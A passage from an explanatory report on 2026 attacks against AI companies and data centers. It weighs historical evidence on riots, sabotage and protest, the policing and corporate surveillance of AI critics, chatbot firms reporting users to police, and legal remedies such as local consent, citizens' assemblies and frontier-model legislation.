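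Wasow used rainfall as an instrumental variable to test whether riots changed votes. Riots broke out in many cities after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968, but fewer people rioted where it rained. He estimates that the riots moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, enough to decide a close election for Richard Nixon. The range is wide, and because rain falls on whole regions at once, wet and dry counties may have differed politically for other reasons.

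Riots do not always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compared votes on school funding in Los Angeles before and after the 1992 riot, in which more than 60 people died. Support for public school spending rose among both Black and white voters. Los Angeles was a liberal city, and the riot followed an obvious injustice, the acquittal of police officers whom people across the country had seen on video beating Rodney King.

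### Violent and nonviolent campaigns compared

The best-known comparison of violent and nonviolent campaigns is Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this is mainly because far more people will join a nonviolent campaign. When those people include friends and relatives of soldiers and officials, the soldiers and officials become less willing to obey orders.

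Critics object that people may take up arms mainly against the harshest governments, in which case violent campaigns would fail more often even if violence worked just as well as nonviolence. The comparison also depends on what counts as nonviolent. In 2018, Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out that many campaigns classed as nonviolent included riots, stone-throwing and arson, and found that such unarmed violence often accompanied successful transitions to democracy. Chenoweth has reported that success rates have fallen since 2010, to under 34% for nonviolent campaigns and about 8% for violent ones.

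In a separate study, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock looked at nonviolent campaigns that had an armed group fighting alongside them. On average, the armed group had no clear effect on whether the campaign succeeded, but campaigns with one tended to attract fewer participants. The antinuclear activists who left after Ryan's murder fit that pattern.

None of these campaigns was about a technology. Unlike a dictator, who falls when enough soldiers and officials stop obeying, a company can keep building a machine as long as it has money, staff and customers. The study is still a reason not to assume that violence is the way to get results. Even critics who think riots sometimes help are describing crowds with wide public support, which no attacker of AI has had.

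### How far this applies to AI

Delaying AI by force would be much harder than stopping Lemóniz. Iberduero had one plant, which it could not move, and Spain was finding that it needed less nuclear power than planned. Several companies in at least two countries are developing advanced AI, and demand for it is growing. If the leading company were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, an attack that closed it for a year would delay AI by three months at most, because the competitor would continue its own work. Damage to one data center would cause even less delay, because its owner could move much of the work to other buildings. Like the Lancashire mill owners, AI companies would fall behind if they gave up a technology that their competitors kept.

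The GM case suggests a kind of pressure that is more effective than sabotage or violence, but it is not easy to copy. A handful of supermarkets could close the British market for GM food, and shoppers lost nothing by refusing it. No small group of buyers has that power over AI, and many people who worry about AI also find it useful.

There is little evidence on how the 2026 attacks affected opinion. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new local data centers was 12 points higher in the summer than before the two April attacks. The attacks evidently did not turn the public in favor of data centers, but the rise does not show that they increased opposition, because hundreds of local disputes were in the news over the same months. A better test would compare people who happened to answer a survey just before April 10 with people who answered the same survey just after it.

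No published account traces a restriction on AI to either April attack. Sabotage came closest to success in Josephine County, Oregon, where the license-plate readers were removed, but residents there had also objected lawfully. In Kansas, if the report is accurate, threats led to opponents of a data center losing the chance to speak to their council in person, which the senders presumably did not want.

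## Policing, protection and the surveillance of critics

An attack on AI can kill someone even if it does nothing to slow the technology, so police, companies and power utilities have to try to prevent it. Guards and spare power lines limit the damage an attacker can do. Threat assessment and intelligence gathering are meant to find attackers before they act, and prosecution comes afterward. Surveillance also affects many people who have done nothing wrong.

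### Guards and spare power lines

Guards are most useful where an attacker has to get past them. Security staff confronted the man accused of firebombing Altman's home when he reached OpenAI's headquarters, and police arrested him with incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026). Five days later, a guard at Anthropic stopped the man who had followed an employee into the lobby.

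Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* quotes Rory Moran, who oversees executive security at a protection company, as reporting "a clear uptick" in interest from technology companies. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Local governments can't afford nearly as much protection as technology companies can. Keeping one guard at a house around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four full-time jobs. Doing so for all 25 members of the Indianapolis council would take about 105 full-time guards.

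In the fall of 2026, guards who patrol the OpenAI and Anthropic campuses authorized a strike over pay, and Anthropic advised its employees to work from home, according to Boguslaw, an investigative reporter writing for *The American Prospect*.

Power networks need a different kind of protection, because nobody can guard every mile of cable. Engineers usually design a network so that any one part can fail without cutting off customers. That works for a storm or a worn-out transformer, but a saboteur may damage several parts at once, as the Berlin blackout showed. Lubrano recommends more redundancy, meaning enough spare capacity that no single point of failure can bring down the rest. Redundancy is expensive, and customers end up paying for it, but it works whatever the attacker's motive, helps after accidents, and doesn't require monitoring people's social media posts.

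### Whether attackers move to easier targets

Better protection in one place may send an attacker somewhere else, an effect known as target substitution. The best-known evidence for it comes from a 1993 study of terrorism by the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler. After airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell and assassinations became more common.

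Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of practical crime-prevention measures. In about a quarter of the observations crime moved elsewhere, and in about as many it also fell in neighboring areas. Many burglars apparently give up when they find a door locked. Someone who believes that humanity is at stake might be more persistent, but might also care only about one executive and have no interest in another target.

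Nobody has shown that people who carry out attacks over AI switch to easier targets when their first choice is protected. Companies should still plan for this, because protecting only the chief executive would leave receptionists and junior researchers as the easiest people to reach.

### Judging threats

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person who has caused concern is moving toward violence. Assessors look at what the person does, such as buying a weapon or watching someone's home. They may then respond without an arrest, by arranging psychiatric treatment, warning the target or asking a court for a restraining order.

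Direct threats are a poor guide to who will attack. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent people in the United States since 1949. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. More had told somebody else, which is why assessors want friends, relatives and colleagues to come forward. Assessors would want to hear about comments like the alleged podcast remark about "Luigi'ing" chief executives, though plenty of people made similar jokes after Brian Thompson's death without attacking anyone.

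### Prosecution and heavier penalties

A prison sentence stops the person who receives it, at least for a time, but it is much less certain that longer sentences deter other people. In a 2013 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. The Frame Breaking Act of 1812 imposed a harsher penalty but did not make convictions easier to get.

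Legislators often raise penalties even when the increase seems unlikely to deter sabotage. After the Dakota Access protests, Oklahoma passed a law in 2017 that allows ten-year prison sentences for damaging critical infrastructure. An organization found to have conspired with a trespasser can be fined ten times as much as the individual, which worried groups that organize lawful protests. Federal law already allowed up to 20 years for serious damage to an energy facility, and a saboteur willing to risk 20 years would probably also risk 25.

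Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in August 2026 that AI should be designated as critical infrastructure in its own right because nearly every other critical sector now depends on it. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that the designation would let companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. His unnamed sources predict that it would be used largely to watch individual critics. The designation wouldn't by itself create any new crime. But energy and information technology are already on the government's list of critical sectors, so supporters ought to explain what protection data centers lack now.

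### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Britain's response to animal-rights extremism is probably the closest modern precedent for a state protecting one industry from intimidation. Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs and chemicals on animals. In 1997 a television documentary showed its staff punching beagles, and in 1999 activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close the company down.

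SHAC concentrated on companies with ties to Huntingdon, including its customers, suppliers, banks and shareholders. A courier firm or a bank had little to lose by dropping one client, so it gave way far more easily than Huntingdon could. Much of the campaign consisted of lawful marches, leaflets and street stalls. But activists also threatened these companies' staff at home, sent hoax bombs, burned cars, and falsely told neighbors that a target was a pedophile. In February 2001 attackers with pickaxe handles beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, outside his house.

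After commercial banks and insurers withdrew, the Bank of England gave Huntingdon an account and the government arranged its insurance. The company could therefore survive losing any supplier that the state was willing to replace.

The SHAC campaign is good evidence that attackers look for weak points, but weaker evidence that protecting one target shifts attacks to others, since its organizers chose suppliers mainly for their willingness to give in, whether or not the laboratories had guards.

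In 2004 the police set up the National Extremism Tactical Coordination Unit to advise companies and help local forces work together. Parliament created two offenses in the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005. Section 145 makes it an offense to commit or threaten a crime or certain civil wrongs with the intention of harming an animal research organization, in a way likely to make someone break off or refuse a contract. Section 146 covers threats against people because of their connection with such an organization. Both carry up to five years in prison.

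In May 2007 police arrested 32 people in raids in Britain and abroad. In January 2009 a court sentenced seven SHAC activists to between four and 11 years for conspiracy to blackmail, a much older offense than those in the 2005 Act. They had offered companies an end to the intimidation in return for cutting ties with Huntingdon. SHAC closed in 2014, when Huntingdon was still in business.

The pharmaceutical industry counted about half as many attacks on property in 2005 as in 2004, and fewer still in 2006. The long prison sentences came four years after this decline began, so they can't explain it. The new law, the police unit and the court injunctions that kept protesters away from homes and laboratories all date from 2003 to 2005, and nobody can separate their effects. Some violence may also have moved abroad. In August 2009 arsonists burned the Austrian holiday home of Daniel Vasella, chief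 executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis, which activists accused of using Huntingdon. The arsonists could have been people displaced from Britain or local sympathizers who would have acted anyway.

The national effort against domestic extremism also harmed lawful protesters. In 2008 Sean Kirtley, who had helped run the website of a campaign against a different laboratory, was sentenced to four and a half years in prison under section 145. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 2009, after he had spent more than a year in prison. Police also kept records in a "domestic extremism" database on John Catt, an elderly peace campaigner with no criminal record who sketched at demonstrations against an arms company. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping these records had violated his right to private life. Catt had nothing to do with animal testing, but police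 monitored him as part of the same national effort.

In March 2006 a US jury convicted six American SHAC activists, mainly under a 1992 law on animal enterprises. They had run a website that published home addresses and celebrated attacks. That November, Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which extended protection to people and businesses connected with an animal enterprise, as section 145 had done in Britain. Its penalties range much more widely, from up to a year in prison for the least serious offenses to life if someone dies. It also applies the word "terrorism" to damage that may hurt nobody.

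The American law exempts peaceful picketing and other expression that the First Amendment protects, but the government still brought a doubtful prosecution under it in 2009, charging four Californians after protests outside researchers' homes. A judge dismissed the indictment in 2010 because it did not specify what each of them was accused of doing.

SHAC had leaders, a website and a demand that a frightened company could meet, and removing a few organizers badly damaged it. Attacks over AI have mostly come from individuals and small cells, so police following the British approach would have few obvious people to arrest.

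### A million false alarms

When attackers don't belong to an organization that the authorities can investigate, the authorities may be tempted to look for them among everyone who shares the attackers' fears. Few people with those fears become violent, so the fears are a poor way to screen for attackers, just as they are a poor explanation for the attacks.

Suppose a test could identify future attackers and was right 99% of the time, for dangerous and harmless people alike. If the government applied it to the roughly 100 million American adults who are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and ten of them were going to attack somebody, the test would probably flag all ten. It would also flag 1% of everyone else, about a million people, or 100,000 false alarms for each real attacker. Clearing them at one working day per person would occupy 4,000 investigators for a year.

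No existing test for political violence is close to 99.99% accurate, and even that accuracy would still leave 10,000 false alarms, or 1,000 for each attacker.

Starting with a smaller group helps far more. Suppose 1,000 people have made specific threats against AI companies' staff and five of them would attack. The 99% test would flag about ten harmless people and probably all five attackers. Threat assessment narrows the group in a similar way, by starting with something a person has done. But screening only people who have made threats would miss any attacker who hadn't, and on Fein and Vossekuil's evidence there would be many of those.

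### Police bulletins about critics of AI

American police forces share intelligence through about 80 fusion centers, set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to connect federal agencies with state and local ones. The center inside the Philadelphia Police Department circulated a bulletin dated December 4, 2025, about possible threats to data centers. *The Intercept* published the document the following June in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026).

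The center's analysts judged that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centers. They had "medium confidence" in the threat but acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" any site near Philadelphia. Their evidence included posts about burning data centers down or visiting them with explosives, a Facebook meme, and references to the war against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*. They also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from extremists.

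A police spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer in June 2026 that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not treat protected speech as criminal. The newspaper could not independently verify the document, and the spokesman would not discuss it. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, called the bulletin an effort to "demonize community opposition" to data centers.

The analysts correctly predicted some violence, and the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco followed four months later. But nothing in the published account would have helped anyone find either attacker. Posts about explosives deserve attention, but including a *Dune* reference in the same bulletin makes them harder to notice, and calling protest an indicator gives local officers a reason to watch people at a zoning meeting. Pennsylvania had a similar problem in 2010, when its governor apologized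 because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

Federal agencies have issued warnings too. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers that its reporters had obtained by May 2026. New York police analysts wrote that upheaval from AI over the next five years might fuel protests that turn into "anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED could not find that term in any public DHS or FBI guide to extremism.

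Prosecutors have brought murder charges against three members of the Zizians, a small group preoccupied with the danger of AI. The New York analysts warned that "paranoid views regarding AI" might spread after the trial. As WIRED points out, milder versions of the same fear are common among AI researchers and at the leading companies, so police cannot use the belief to decide whom to investigate.

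WIRED links these reports to a presidential memorandum of September 2025, which it describes as an instruction to target anyone with "anti-American" or "anti-capitalism" beliefs. The memorandum is narrower than that description. It lists such beliefs as common features of political violence and directs agencies to investigate the violence and those who organize or fund it. Civil liberties lawyers reasonably worry that officers told to look for these beliefs will investigate people for holding them.

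A Justice Department warning in September 2026 added to that worry. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, reports that the department told people who further a foreign power's goals in "any public activity", including demonstrations, to notify the government or risk prosecution. The warning named no protests. Trump had begun posting about Chinese influence on opponents of AI two days earlier, and Klippenstein infers from this that the warning was aimed at them.

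Critics call this securitization, the treatment of a political dispute as a security threat. Lubrano thinks it helps the most radical opponents, because it seems to confirm their claim that technology serves surveillance and repression. It may also deter moderate people from attending hearings. Officials can reply that they would face much harsher criticism if they ignored posts about explosives and a bombing followed. They can meet their responsibility to prevent violence by recording specific threats and leaving out people whose only connection to violence is an opinion.

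### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

Companies also watch their critics. In October 2026, Boguslaw described a job posting in which Anthropic sought a specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats. The posting listed activism as a threat alongside terrorism and crime. In a podcast interview, one of the company's security managers said that a monitoring service had given the company an hour's notice that a protest would start early. Staff then took an executive into a hotel by a service entrance.

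Boguslaw calls this "pre-crime", a term borrowed from science fiction. In the podcast, another manager described "proactive and predictive and preventative" work on threats. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. It had told *The Wall Street Journal* in July that its "person-of-interest process" for tracking concerning behavior lets it "catch escalation patterns early". The newspaper found that Anthropic's security team was already tracking several people involved in incidents that the company later reported to police.

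The company has good reason to keep such a list, since people have come to its door talking about murder and threatened its employees' children. Using another entrance to avoid a demonstration also does the demonstrators no harm. But putting activism and terrorism in one job description is risky, because someone listed in a private file for organizing a march could be reported to the police as a person of interest. The First Amendment restrains the government but not a company, so a protester may have no way to learn of the file or correct it.

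### When a chatbot company calls the police

AI companies also know what their users type. In November 2026 a South Korean man in his 40s told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he would blow up the company's headquarters. Police said he was apparently joking after becoming frustrated with its answers. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) cites local reports that Anthropic passed his message and account details to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. On December 2 officers accompanied by a tactical unit searched his home in Namyangju, near Seoul, for explosives. They found nothing dangerous and closed the case.

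Anthropic handled an earlier threat differently. In 2025 it told San Francisco police about a user who had written that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that the company did not give police the transcripts, and Boguslaw reports that it cited its internal policy. The man later said he had been joking, and police did not arrest him. Withholding the chats may have protected his privacy, but officers had to assess an alleged death threat without reading it.

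US law lets a company give a user's messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. It does not generally require companies to report such emergencies, but the government encourages them to. *Tech Sector Outreach* (2025), a guide for online services from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes signs that a user may be preparing violence.

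Failing to report a dangerous user to the police can be disastrous. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content but decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. No one can be sure that a report would have prevented the killings, but any company would be inclined to report more after a case like this.

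Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, sympathizes with the companies because they could face serious liability if they kept quiet and a crime followed. He also expects them to report too many people, and to feel more pressure to do so as they become more hated. Companies have little incentive to hold back, because reporting someone who was only joking loses them one customer at most, even though it may send armed officers to that person's home.

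A threat typed into a chatbot is also hard to classify. The attackers Fein and Vossekuil studied seldom threatened their targets but often confided in someone else, and some users treat a chatbot as a confidant. Others type things they would never say to a person, because they assume nobody is listening. Context might distinguish these users, such as whether someone had asked about an executive's movements or had only lost patience with a bad answer, but police can't weigh that context unless they see it.

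The public cannot tell how often companies make these calls. Anthropic's report on government requests for July to December 2025 lists two demands for the content of users' chats, 20 for other account data and no emergency requests. The company provided data in nine cases. Those figures cover only government requests, so they leave out reports the company makes on its own initiative. Publishing the number of users it reports, and how many of them police later charged, would show whether the threshold for reporting is too low, without identifying anyone.

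## Keeping legal routes open: governance that could prevent violence

If some people attack a technology because they think nobody in authority will act, a legal remedy they trust should prevent some attacks. Abrams (2026) makes this argument about AI in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*. She wants policymakers to respond to legitimate complaints and the police to look only for signs of violent intent. When she wrote in June 2026, fourteen US states were considering moratoria on data centers, and she thinks such measures might relieve some of the pressure behind the violence.

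Testing whether better legal remedies reduce attacks on AI would be very hard because attacks are rare. Suppose half the states adopted such remedies, and that each half would otherwise average two attacks a year. If the remedies prevented half the attacks, the expected difference would be one attack a year. Even if the remedies had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about four years out of five. The best evidence therefore comes from older disputes, especially over nuclear power.

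### Nuclear protests and the clash at Creys-Malville

In the 1980s, researchers often explained protest by a country's "political opportunity structure", meaning how open its institutions are to challengers. In 1986 the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued that opponents of nuclear power used hearings and lawsuits where the system was open, as in Sweden and the United States, and turned to confrontation where it was closed, as in France and West Germany. *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), by the sociologist Dieter Rucht, compared the movements in France, West Germany and the United States and called the concept "too simplistic" to explain their differences. Veilleux-Lepage concludes from Rucht's work that governments' responses mattered at least as much as the openness of their institutions. Governments that offered dialogue and concessions early avoided the worst escalation,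 while those that dismissed or repressed their opponents faced more radical opposition.

Two disputes on the Rhine show what an early concession could do. *Towards a 'Europe of Struggles'?* (Tompkins, 2020) describes how French and German activists occupied the site of a planned chemical plant at Marckolsheim, France, in September 1974. They built a "friendship house" and held concerts. After five months the French authorities withdrew the plant's permit. In February 1975 activists occupied the site of a nuclear power station at Wyhl, on the German side. Police evicted them after two days, but they returned after a rally of 28,000 people and stayed for almost nine months. The authorities eventually abandoned the project. Both occupations were illegal and largely peaceful.

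The French government handled Creys-Malville, near Lyon, very differently. It planned to build Superphénix there, a large reactor that would run on plutonium. Schneider (2009), in *Fast Breeder Reactors in France*, reports that the public inquiry lasted one month in 1974. A parliamentary committee later called the local consultation "minimal". About 50 municipalities in the region opposed the project. Site work began in April 1976, more than a year before the official authorization.

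On July 31, 1977, about 50,000 people demonstrated near the site. The protest turned violent, and a riot police grenade killed Vital Michalon, a teacher. Another demonstrator lost a foot and a third lost a hand. Pastural's *Twentieth anniversary of the death of Vital Michalon* recounts that the authorities claimed at the time that he had suffered a heart attack. Three days after the clash, a minister announced that construction would continue. In January 1982 someone fired missiles at the unfinished reactor, damaging its wall but injuring nobody, according to Multinational Monitor's *French Nuclear Reactor Hit by Protest Missiles* (1982). An anonymous caller said the attacker was a pacifist and ecologist.

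The sequence fits the hypothesis, but it involves only one attack, four and a half years after a demonstration of 50,000 people, almost none of whom ever attacked anything. Tompkins also writes that the success at Wyhl made the West German authorities determined to prevent other occupations, which led to violent clashes at Brokdorf in 1976 and Grohnde in 1977, and that the French authorities followed their example. The concession kept the peace at Wyhl but may have contributed to harsher policing elsewhere.

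Lawsuits eventually worked against Superphénix, but a resident who objected in 1974 would have waited 23 years for it to close. France's highest administrative court cancelled its restart license in 1991 and its operating permit in February 1997, and a new government that included the Greens announced its closure that June. By then, technical faults and cheap uranium had removed most of the reason for running it.

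Comparisons of whole countries are also unreliable. Hilson, a legal scholar, argues that Kitschelt's study is far from robust in its treatment of litigation. Comparing disputes within one country helps, because the national institutions are mostly the same. In *Protest Politics in Germany*, Karapin compares nine such cases to explain why some protesters kept to conventional methods while others became militant. This research gives fair support to the claim that dismissive governments and violent policing can radicalize a movement, but much weaker support to the claim that giving opponents a better hearing would stop a lone attacker.

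### What people accept when they lose

Researchers in procedural justice study how the fairness of a process affects people's willingness to accept its result. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities made decisions fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate and to obey the law. But Tyler asked about offenses such as speeding and littering, which are much less serious than arson.

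A 1997 study by Raymond Paternoster and colleagues looked at violence more directly. It followed men in Milwaukee whom police had suspected of domestic assault. Among those arrested, men who felt that the police had treated them fairly were less likely to commit another assault than men who felt unfairly treated. The researchers could not assign fair treatment at random, so calmer men may have had calmer arrests and been less likely to reoffend anyway.

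In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some participants comment on a task before the experimenter set its terms, others only afterward, and others not at all. Even people who commented too late to change anything judged the process fairer than people who never got to comment. But meaningless hearings could still backfire. Other experiments, by Robert Folger and colleagues, found a "frustration effect", in which having a say made people less satisfied with a bad result, particularly if they learned that others also thought it unfair. Neighbors fighting a data center are likely to learn this about each other because they talk often.

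### Consent before construction

A community that can refuse a project before anyone has spent much money on it has a reason to negotiate instead of resisting. Swedish municipalities have long had this power over many large projects. *Peoples' movements and protests*, an activist history, credits the municipalities' control of planning with helping to postpone the country's nuclear program in 1973.

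Sweden later used local consent to find a site for its nuclear waste. Residents of Storuman and Malå voted against hosting it in the 1990s, and the waste company looked elsewhere. Two municipalities that already had nuclear plants, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, then competed for the repository. Under a 2009 agreement the industry promised extra investment in both, with about three-quarters of it going to the one that lost. Östhammar's council voted in favor in 2020. Its residents were used to nuclear power and many worked in the industry, and a town without that experience might have refused.

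Offering people money to accept a project can also reduce their support for it. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste site, and just over half said yes. When the researchers added an offer of compensation, support fell to about a quarter. Apparently, many residents had thought of accepting the site as a civic duty, and the money looked to them like a bribe.

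A poor county might accept a data center for the tax revenue while the utility spreads the cost of new power lines across customers in several other counties, who have no say in the decision.

### Appeals that change the system

Someone needs the authority to reverse an automated decision, but Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why reversing one decision at a time is not enough. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated calculation, much simpler than today's AI, to demand that people repay welfare benefits. The calculation spread their annual income evenly across the year, so someone who worked for six months and was unemployed for six could appear to have cheated.

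People could appeal Robodebt demands, and some won. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, though an appeal might have produced a binding precedent, and it kept sending the same demands to other people for more than two years. It eventually refunded more than A$700 million. A better rule would have required the department to suspend the method once a tribunal found it unlawful, then repay everyone affected without waiting for complaints. Robodebt's victims are known for suing the government rather than attacking it, which suggests that people can stay peaceful even when individual appeals don't stop an unlawful practice.

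Naming a responsible official narrows the accountability gap, but it also makes that person easier for someone angry to find. Agencies can reduce that risk by publishing an office and a telephone number and keeping home addresses private.

Regulators cannot always enforce their rulings against companies. Pi and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that did not pay European privacy fines and had no offices or assets in the EU. They advise people who win a dispute over AI to treat implementing the decision as a separate stage that needs continued pressure.

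### A share for displaced workers

In 1960 the union of dockworkers on the US West Coast agreed to let employers introduce labor-saving machinery. In return, employers promised not to lay off registered workers and paid about $5 million a year into a fund for wage guarantees and early retirement. Unlike the Luddites, the dockworkers had a legal union, and it could close the ports. The agreement did much less for casual workers and for younger men who joined later, and in 1971 the union began a strike that lasted more than four months.

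An illustrator with twenty clients has no employer to make such a deal with, so help would have to come from the government. The United States had a program for workers who could show that they had lost their jobs to foreign trade, but it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Proving that AI caused a layoff would often be harder, because a company can cut staff for several reasons. Wage insurance or unemployment pay that doesn't depend on why someone lost work would avoid this problem but cost more.

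Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied 25 European countries from 1919 to 2008 and found more riots, demonstrations, assassinations and other unrest in years when governments cut spending. This suggests that government support can prevent unrest during hard times, although it offers little evidence about people whose main loss is pride in their work.

### Testing and disclosure

Whistleblower law protects some employees who report a danger, but independent testers and investigators can find problems even when no employee dares to report them. Their findings also give frightened people better evidence than a company's assurances.

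After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board investigated. It reported publicly that the backup driver had been looking at her phone, that Uber had not designed its software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, and that the company's safety culture was poor. But the board can only recommend changes, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Although residents could learn how Uber had failed, the court punished only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

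Secrecy can make disclosure less useful to the public. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but the public will get only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. Anonymity may encourage companies to be frank with officials, but a worried citizen won't learn from the summaries which company was responsible.

### Citizens' assemblies

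A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, debate a question and recommend a policy. *Rethinking EU Digital Policies* (Youngs, 2025) calls for the EU to involve citizens in technology policy through democratic innovations of this general kind. An assembly could show someone who fears AI as a whole, and has no local project to oppose, that ordinary people are helping to decide what happens.

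France held a citizens' assembly on climate change after the yellow vest protests. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of its 150 members "without filter". He rejected three of the 149 proposals almost immediately, and his government weakened or dropped many more. At their last meeting, in February 2021, members rated the government's handling of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

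Macron's promise caused much of the damage, because he had offered more power than he was willing to give up. The German-speaking region of Belgium makes a smaller commitment. Since 2019 its parliament has had to debate the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and explain why it rejects any of them. The region has fewer than 80,000 people, and nobody knows how well this would work for a national decision about AI. Randomly chosen citizens also can't halt anything unless the government they advise has the power to halt it.

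### The power to stop a dangerous model

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation for the companies that build the most powerful models. These companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

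If this worked, someone who feared extinction would have an authority to petition, just as a neighbor of a data center can petition a council. The law would also bind competitors, which a company can't do by slowing down on its own. The law could fail if the government never used its power, if evaluators came to depend on the companies they inspected, or if developers in other countries continued their work.

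Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Rules with high fixed costs can protect large companies, since a large firm can easily afford a $10 million-a-year legal department that would ruin a small one. That objection applies well to paperwork but less well to a waiting period for the strongest models, which would mostly delay the leading companies. Lawmakers could partly address it by setting the threshold high enough to spare small developers and by paying evaluators from public funds.

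Supporters and critics would also disagree about the effect on public trust. Supporters can argue that people will trust the technology more if someone outside the companies can stop it. Critics can answer that a law designed by a chief executive will look like further proof that the industry runs the government. Trust in both the companies and the government is already low. Abrams cites surveys in which 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI and 31% trusted their government to regulate it responsibly. Abrams also cites a survey in which voters thought by two to one that the Trump administration was too close to big technology companies.

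The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. The Senate rejected one attempt in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override, or preempt, many of them.

Supporters of preemption fear 50 conflicting sets of rules. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* backs the White House plan and warns that exaggerated fears could hold back AI, just as they once held back nuclear power and so caused many deaths from dirtier fuels. On this view, a single national standard would let people benefit from AI sooner, and they might come to trust it as they use it.

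Opponents expect the reverse. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* blames Trump's order and the industry's lobbying for a critical accountability gap, and quotes Lubrano as saying that when authorities fail to regulate, "people affected are going to take action". The article overstates the order's effect when it says the order blocks state restrictions, because a president cannot repeal a state law. Still, the worry is reasonable. A strong federal law in place of state laws would give people a different place to take their complaints, but if Congress cancelled the state laws and put little in their place, many people would have nowhere to go. Anyone who claimed that the system was closed could then cite that as an example.

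### How companies talk about AI

Companies could also address institutional closure without any new law by no longer presenting AI as inevitable. The experts in Combs's July 2026 article think that presenting it this way can make people desperate. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, Maréchal (2026) objects that public debate already treats it as settled fact that AI will transform everything and that people "can only adapt".

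In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams compares warnings of AI catastrophe with the end-times beliefs that the Islamic State used to justify its brutality. She argues that people who expect the world to end may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She also says that companies must be open about the risks, but asks them to rely on facts rather than fear. Her evidence is a few violent cases, and she doesn't compare them with the millions of people who heard the same warnings and did nothing violent.

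Whether companies should tone down their warnings depends partly on whether they mean them. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who talk of extinction are advertising how important their work is, and that this distracts from the harm AI already does. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that such talk was "not a marketing stunt". In the same statement, which Solnit quotes in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026), he said that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

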